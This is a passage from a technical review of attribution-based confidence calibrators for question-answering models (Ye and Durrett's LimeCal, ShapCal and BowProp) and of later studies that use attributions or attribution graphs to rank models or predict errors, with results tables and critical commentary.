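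When LimeCal is trained on TriviaQA and tested on HotpotQA, or the reverse, it keeps more than half of the gain over MaxProb that it gets from training on the test domain. Every calibrator does worse than MaxProb when it is transferred to or from adversarial SQuAD. BowProp falls furthest below MaxProb, by 4.8 points when it moves from adversarial SQuAD to TriviaQA, and LimeCal falls 4.3 points below when it moves from adversarial SQuAD to HotpotQA. Ye and Durrett find the failure unsurprising because adversarial SQuAD is so artificial. Still, a calibrator that works very well in one domain can be worse than no calibrator in another, and the user would need labelled examples from the new domain to find out.

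Another experiment follows Kamath and colleagues' design, in which half the test questions come from SQuAD and half from another dataset. The calibrators were trained on 1,000 SQuAD questions and 1,000 from one of the three other datasets. LimeCal did best in all nine combinations of training and test data, beating BowProp by 0.4 to 6.6 points.

On a mixture of SQuAD and adversarial SQuAD, a calibrator trained partly on TriviaQA scored 90.9, compared with 85.3 for BowProp and 85.0 for MaxProb. The task differs from the one in the table above, so the results don't contradict each other. The model does much better on ordinary SQuAD questions than on adversarial ones, so a calibrator can score well by ranking the ordinary questions first, even if it can't tell right from wrong answers among the adversarial ones. Ye and Durrett note that passage and answer lengths are of little help here because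 the two datasets look so similar. Attributions may help separate them. The published score covers the whole mixture, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from separating the datasets and how much from detecting errors within each one.

### Fine-tuning on the same 500 examples

A user who can change the model's parameters could use the 500 examples to fine-tune it instead. Ye and Durrett tried this with the SQuAD model and ranked the fine-tuned model's answers by its own probabilities.

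| Measure | Adversarial SQuAD | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average F1, original model | 68.0 | 62.1 | 66.3 |
| Average F1, fine-tuned model | 84.3 | 64.0 | 70.8 |
| Coverage AUC, original model with LimeCal | 83.9 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Coverage AUC, fine-tuned model with MaxProb | 92.7 | 77.6 | 82.5 |

(The published version of this comparison gives LimeCal 82.9 on adversarial SQuAD. That figure and the accuracy beside it are ShapCal's in the main results, so the table here uses LimeCal's main result, 83.9. Fine-tuning wins by a wide margin either way.)

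Fine-tuning is better on adversarial SQuAD and HotpotQA, and LimeCal is slightly better on TriviaQA. Fine-tuning changes the answers, while LimeCal only reorders them. On HotpotQA, fine-tuning's lead of 4.3 points is about the same as the rise in average F1, so the lead seems to come from better answers rather than a better ranking. On TriviaQA, the fine-tuned model gives slightly better answers, but its probabilities rank them less well than LimeCal ranks the original model's answers. A user with full access could also fine-tune the model and then train a calibrator for it, but Ye and Durrett did not test this combination.

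The result on adversarial SQuAD probably overstates what fine-tuning achieves. The misleading sentence is always the last one in the passage, so a model can learn to ignore the last sentence. Jia and Liang saw this when they trained an older model on such passages. Its F1 on adversarial questions rose from 34.8 to 70.4, but it scored only 39.2 when they moved the misleading sentence to the beginning and used different false answers. Liu, Schwartz and Smith suspected the same shortcut in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019). Fine-tuning a model on 400 adversarial examples closed more than 60% of the gap between its adversarial and ordinary scores, but made it substantially worse on ordinary SQuAD. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) proposes preventing the shortcut by varying the false answers and the position of the misleading sentence in the training data.

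In *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, Chen and Tanrikulu (2024) measured how much of the gain from adversarial fine-tuning depends on sentence order. Fine-tuning a small model on 700 adversarial examples raised its F1 on the adversarial set by about 10 points, but only by about five when they shuffled the sentences in each test passage. The model also lost about two points on both ordinary SQuAD and TriviaQA. In Ye and Durrett's experiments, the model fine-tuned on adversarial SQuAD had a coverage AUC of 65.8 on HotpotQA, about ten points lower than the original model's.

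LimeCal cannot directly use this shortcut, because none of its features record where a word appears in the passage. Its advantage on adversarial SQuAD depends instead on how the program changes names and other words in the question. If the position of the misleading sentence varied, fine-tuning would probably lose some of its lead over LimeCal.

### What to check before using the method

Since the benefit varies so much between datasets, users need to measure it on their own data. They can begin with the alternatives that need the fewest queries to the black box. BowProp needs one for each labelled example. Fine-tuning a public model needs none, and on a simple classification task it may make the calibrator unnecessary. If the black box's owner offers fine-tuning, that is worth trying too, preferably with a test on data that doesn't share the quirks of the training examples.

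If these alternatives aren't good enough, the user can compute attributions for the labelled examples and check whether LimeCal beats BowProp. A small gain will be hard to detect, because an accuracy of 70% measured on 100 held-out examples has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Cross-validation, which tests every example on a forest trained without it, uses all 500 examples and reduces the margin to about four. Comparing both calibrators on the same examples helps somewhat, but 500 examples will rarely be enough to confirm a one-point gain like the one on TriviaQA. A gain as large as the one on adversarial SQuAD would be much easier to detect.

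The gain also has to justify the number of queries. Suppose a user has 10,000 questions like those in TriviaQA and wants to answer the half that the calibrator scores highest. Computing the attributions takes about 20 million queries. According to Ye and Durrett's results, using LimeCal instead of BowProp would raise the average F1 of the released answers from 79.1 to 79.6, equivalent to replacing 25 completely wrong answers out of 5,000 with right ones. On questions like those in adversarial SQuAD, the average would rise from 76.1 to 84.2, equivalent to replacing about 400. The computation can be prohibitive even in research. Sachdeva, Tutek and Gurevych (2023) used the same set-up with 500 training examples in *CATfOOD*, but only with SHAP, because LIME required too much computation for the number of experiments they wanted to run.

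## What later studies changed and found

Ye and Durrett's calibrator predicts whether each of a model's answers is correct. They and two colleagues in Austin also studied whether attributions can help a developer choose between models.

### Ranking models with ten examples

Singhal, Forristal and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples*, consider a developer who must choose among several models that do equally well on familiar data, but who has only ten labelled examples from a new domain. Picking the model that gets the most of the ten right is unreliable, because so few examples give a noisy estimate of accuracy and often a tie. Singhal and colleagues asked whether attributions could reveal which models had learned to rely on misleading patterns.

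Two of their test sets come from HANS, a collection of sentence pairs that exposes shortcuts in NLI models. One tests whether a model predicts entailment whenever the second sentence appears word for word inside the first. For example, "the judge near the lawyer slept" contains "the lawyer slept" but does not entail it. The other tests whether a model accepts any clause of the first sentence as true, even one that follows "unless". A third test set, PAWS, tests whether a model can tell if two sentences are paraphrases when they differ only in the order of some words, such as "a good person becomes bad" and "a bad person becomes good".

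For each test set, the researchers designed a score that measures attribution to the relevant words, such as "unless" or the swapped words in PAWS. They ranked the models by their average score over the ten examples. The models were copies of RoBERTa that they had fine-tuned to differ in quality on the new domain. The table shows how often each method ranked a pair of models correctly, averaged over hundreds of samples of ten examples. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

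| Ranking method | PAWS (%) | HANS, word sequences (%) | HANS, clauses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the ten examples | 88.7 | 90.6 | 81.6 |
| Best attribution score designed for the test set | 91.4 | 91.3 | 87.1 |
| Best general-purpose attribution score | 74.3 | 69.2 | 75.2 |

The designed scores beat accuracy by 0.7 to 5.5 points, but only when the design suited the task. A second score for PAWS, also based on the swapped words, reached 76.2%. The score that worked best on word sequences fell to 60.5% on PAWS and 68.6% on clauses. Accuracy needs no such design, but it may do better on these test sets than it would elsewhere. Their makers built them to defeat particular shortcuts, so a wrong answer is a sign that the model used the shortcut.

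Attributions helped most when two models were nearly equal in accuracy. In an artificial task where the researchers knew which feature a model ought to use, they compared two models with accuracies of 95% and 98%. Choosing by accuracy on ten examples identified the better model only 58% of the time, while choosing by attribution score identified it every time.

The scores were much less dependable when the models had different architectures. On PAWS, the researchers compared ELECTRA, which had an accuracy of 80.5%, with two versions of RoBERTa, which had accuracies of 69.7% and 82.9%. A score based on the total attribution to each sentence ranked one of these pairs correctly in 99.8% of samples and the other in none. ELECTRA's accuracy lies between those of the two RoBERTas, so the score must have ranked it either above both or below both. The score apparently reflected a difference between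 architectures that was unrelated to their performance, so a developer could see the same ranking in every sample and still choose the weaker model.

Singhal and colleagues conclude that accuracy is the more reliable guide for a developer who knows little about the domain shift in advance. They cite a similar result for images by Adebayo and colleagues (2022), who found attributions ineffective in practice for detecting shortcuts the user didn't already know about. A calibrator avoids part of this problem because it learns from 500 labelled examples which attributions matter. But it can use only the properties its designer supplied, and the next group of researchers objected to those properties.

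### A partial replication on six datasets

Sachdeva and colleagues objected that Ye and Durrett's method discards the meaning of words by adding up attributions by part of speech, and that Ye and Durrett had tried only attribution methods that work on a black box. Sachdeva and colleagues therefore added methods that use the model's attention and gradients. They also gave the calibrator a numerical summary of what the most important words mean. To compute this summary, they took the model's internal representations of the top 10% of words in the passage and the top 20% in the answer, compressed each to ten numbers, and averaged them.

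They also changed the question-answering model by training RoBERTa on an enlarged version of SQuAD, with new questions and answers that larger language models wrote based on the existing ones. They hoped this variety would make the model rely on better evidence, and so make its attributions more useful to a calibrator.

Their appendix also gives results with and without SHAP features for a RoBERTa model trained only on SQuAD. The table lists the AUC for this model and for one trained with extra questions from Flan-UL2, an open language model. The SQuAD-only results are close to an independent replication of ShapCal, and they add three datasets: Natural Questions, NewsQA and BioASQ, which covers biomedical questions.

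| Dataset | Original model, probability only | Original model, SHAP | Original model, integrated gradients | Retrained model, SHAP | Retrained model, SHAP and word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial SQuAD | 68.5 | 84.3 | 77.9 | 85.4 | 88.4 |
| TriviaQA | 58.3 | 71.8 | 72.2 | 75.3 | 75.3 |
| HotpotQA | 74.0 | 75.5 | 74.6 | 81.1 | 81.2 |
| Natural Questions | 70.1 | 77.9 | 77.7 | 81.4 | 81.5 |
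| NewsQA | 71.3 | 75.2 | 76.2 | 77.4 | 77.5 |
| BioASQ | 72.1 | 76.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 |

SHAP features improve the original model's score on all six datasets, by 1.5 to 15.8 points. It is hard to tell how much of this gain comes from the attributions, because Sachdeva and colleagues did not include a baseline like BowProp. Their probability-only calibrator is also a weak baseline, since it receives only a thresholded model probability. On TriviaQA, SHAP features beat this calibrator by 13.5 points, whereas ShapCal beat MaxProb by only 1.5 in Ye and Durrett's experiments.

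On adversarial SQuAD, SHAP scores about six points higher than any attribution method that uses attention or gradients. On the other five datasets, all the methods score within two points of one another, although they compute attributions in very different ways. Perhaps they all find the same important words, or perhaps the calibrator mostly uses information that does not depend on the attribution method, such as which kinds of words are present. Either way, a user with only black-box access to a model seems to lose little by being limited to SHAP.

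Giving the calibrator word meanings adds three points on adversarial SQuAD and at most 0.1 elsewhere in the table. The objection that sums discard meaning is therefore correct, but it seems to matter little outside that dataset. The gain on adversarial SQuAD may be another effect of the dataset's artificial construction. For instance, if the program that writes the misleading sentences reuses its false answers, a calibrator given word meanings could learn to recognise them.

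Retraining helped on every dataset, but it also changed the answers. On HotpotQA, the model's average F1 rose by 5.4 points and the AUC by 5.6. If this is the coverage AUC that Ye and Durrett used, as the shared set-up suggests, better answers could account for most of the AUC gain. The calibrator's accuracy at predicting whether answers were right fell from 72.0% to 70.7% on TriviaQA and from 76.9% to 73.9% on Natural Questions.

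Sachdeva and colleagues also conclude that calibrators work better with concise explanations. They base this on a measure called sufficiency, which is high if a model's confidence in an answer doesn't fall much when it is given only the most important words. Their figures don't support this conclusion well. With SHAP, the model retrained on Flan-UL2's questions has a lower sufficiency than the original model (0.48 against 0.51), yet its AUC is higher on all six datasets. A model retrained on questions from an older generator has the lowest sufficiency, 0.41, and still matches or beats the original on five datasets.

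### Using explanations during training

In *Calibration Meets Explanation*, Li, Hu and Chen (2022) cite Ye and Durrett and use attributions to train the model itself to give better probabilities. They drop Ye and Durrett's separate calibrator and hand-made properties. They reason that a model should not be confident when it finds no strong evidence for any label.

For each training example, they multiply the overall size of the attributions by the model's confidence. They then compare this product between examples the model gets wrong and examples it gets right. If the wrong example has the larger product, they add the squared difference to the training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. The model learns to avoid combining strong attributions with high confidence on the examples it gets wrong. The attributions come from attention weights and gradients, which take little computation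 during training.

Li and colleagues measured expected calibration error, not how well the probabilities rank right answers above wrong ones. The table compares ordinary RoBERTa with their version on data from new domains, with and without temperature scaling.

| Task in the new domain | Ordinary | Li and colleagues' method | Ordinary, with temperature scaling | Li and colleagues' method, with temperature scaling |
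|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI | 3.62 | 1.57 | 1.46 | 1.01 |
| Paraphrase detection | 9.55 | 9.26 | 7.86 | 1.71 |
| Choosing a continuation | 11.93 | 9.01 | 11.22 | 1.44 |

On the last two tasks, neither the new training method nor temperature scaling reduces calibration error much alone, but together they remove most of it. Accuracy stays about the same. Li and colleagues did not compare their method with Ye and Durrett's because the attributions would have taken too much computation. They call their models black boxes because the models' workings are hard to interpret, but their method, unlike Ye and Durrett's, only works for someone who can train the model.

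### Predicting errors from inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internals can trace how information passes through it instead of only measuring the influence of each input word. Several recent studies use such traces to predict errors. They test whether information about how a model reached its answer remains useful when the task changes, though their methods don't help a black-box user.

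Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, examined the individual steps Llama 3.1 8B writes when working through a problem. They replaced some of the model's components with close substitutes whose activity is easier to interpret. For each step, they then built an attribution graph, a map of which input words and internal features influenced which others and how strongly. They summarised each graph in a fixed list of numbers, such as how many features were active and how densely they were connected, and trained a classifier made of decision trees to predict from these numbers whether the step was correct. The design resembles Ye and Durrett's but uses statistics about the graph instead of sums over word classes.

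The researchers tested it on logical expressions, arithmetic and GSM8K, a set of math word problems. The table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong step gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 50. The last row shows the best method that uses only the model's output scores.

| Classifier trained on | Tested on logic | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
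|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 75.9 | 69.6 | 44.4 |
| Arithmetic | 61.6 | 92.5 | 57.0 |
| GSM8K | 45.8 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| All three | 65.2 | 90.5 | 70.6 |
| None (best output-based score) | 58.8 | 76.5 | 62.6 |

The classifier easily beats the output-based scores when it has training examples from the same task. When it is applied to a new task, it does worse than those scores in five of six cases, and worse than guessing in two. Training on all three tasks restores most of the performance, which suggests that errors show up differently in each task and the classifier needs examples from all of them. Ye and Durrett's calibrators also failed to transfer to and from adversarial SQuAD, and full access to the model evidently does not solve the problem.

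Even on familiar tasks, the classifier flags too many correct steps to be a practical filter. To catch 95% of the wrong steps in GSM8K, it would also flag about 80% of the right ones. Zhao and colleagues say it takes too much computation for routine use and present it as a tool for studying errors. In one case, they used it to find an internal feature associated with multiplication that was active too early in an arithmetic problem. When they switched the feature off, the model did the addition first and reached the right answer.

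Huang, Tao and colleagues had more success with changed inputs in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025). They start from tasks where researchers already know something about how a model finds the answer. In one task, Llama 3 8B must say whether an item's price lies between two bounds. The model has to compare the price with each bound, and earlier work had shown how to locate intermediate results of this kind in its internal state.

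Huang and colleagues judge a new answer by taking the part of the model's internal state that should hold the intermediate result and copying it into the model's processing of other questions that it has answered correctly. If the model handled the new question in the usual way, the copied state should change those other answers predictably. The more often this happens, the more likely the new answer is to be right. The method needs no examples of wrong answers, but it has to run the model several times for each question.

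When the researchers changed the currency symbol in the price questions, the copying method's AUROC fell from 90.7 to 85.6. The AUROC of a conventional classifier, trained on the model's internal state at the last word of the prompt, fell from 95.5 to 62.7. The researchers tested ten such changes, including spelling errors, rephrased prompts and other languages, and the copying method did best on eight.

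These are much smaller shifts than a move from arithmetic to word problems, because the task stays the same. As with the scores for HANS and PAWS, the method's results are also best when someone already understands how the model should solve the task. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of subjects, the method scored 78.5 on familiar questions, slightly below the 81.0 for the model's own probability. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because the questions have little in common except their format.

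A third study is closer to the original question-answering experiments. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3 8B questions from HotpotQA and two similar datasets, along with retrieved passages. They built attribution graphs for its answers and trained a neural network to distinguish the graphs of right and wrong answers. With at most 500 labelled answers per dataset, about as many as Ye and Durrett used, the network was on average 11.5% more accurate than asking Llama whether its answer was correct. The researchers tested each trained network only on the dataset its training examples came from, so it is unclear whether it would have the same trouble with new tasks as the reasoning classifier.

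In a version of the test that mixed relevant and irrelevant passages, Guo and colleagues also found that the model processed the question less thoroughly before giving a wrong answer. The question's words influenced each other less, and the question had more direct influence on parts of the answer that matched the passages. When they adjusted the model's attention to counteract this, its accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%. The weaker processing of the question fits Ye and Durrett's finding on adversarial SQuAD that low attribution to names in the question is a warning sign of a wrong answer.

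### Limits of attributions as a diagnosis

Attributions might also show that a model will do badly in a new domain, before anyone labels examples from it. Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, tested this idea on models that classify tweets and reviews of films, products and hotels as positive or negative. They measured how much average attributions changed between domains and compared this with the drop in performance. Across 12 pairs of domains, three versions of the measure had correlations of 0.21, 0.007 and 0.04 with the drop.

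One problem was that words common to both domains, such as "great" and "terrible", tend to have stable attributions, while the words that cause trouble often appear in only one domain. Twelve pairs are also too few to rule out a moderate relationship. The measure's failure does not contradict Ye and Durrett's results, because the measure compares whole domains without labels, while their results concern individual answers and depend on labels. It does suggest that a user can't just watch for changes in the attributions instead of labelling data.

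Even when someone knows that an answer is wrong, attributions don't always explain the error. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, studied errors by small open models on four benchmarks, using a method that requires access to a model's internals. For each error, they looked for the first wrong word and an alternative that would have led to a correct answer. They then measured which parts of the input had made the model choose the wrong word over the alternative. They found a suitable pair of words for only 17% to 41% of the errors, depending on the benchmark.

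In those cases, attributions to the input were usually enough to suggest a cause on the tests of instruction following, coding and tool use. The most common pattern was too little weight on a relevant word. One model used a comma after the user had forbidden commas, and the attributions showed that the word "commas" in the instruction had not counted against using one. In a larger model, it did. Many of the mathematical errors remained unexplained even after Tan and colleagues traced the influence through the model's layers. In one, the model wrote the wrong digit while calculating a power, and no word in the prompt was an obvious cause. A calibrator that relies on attributions to words would probably have little useful information in such a case.
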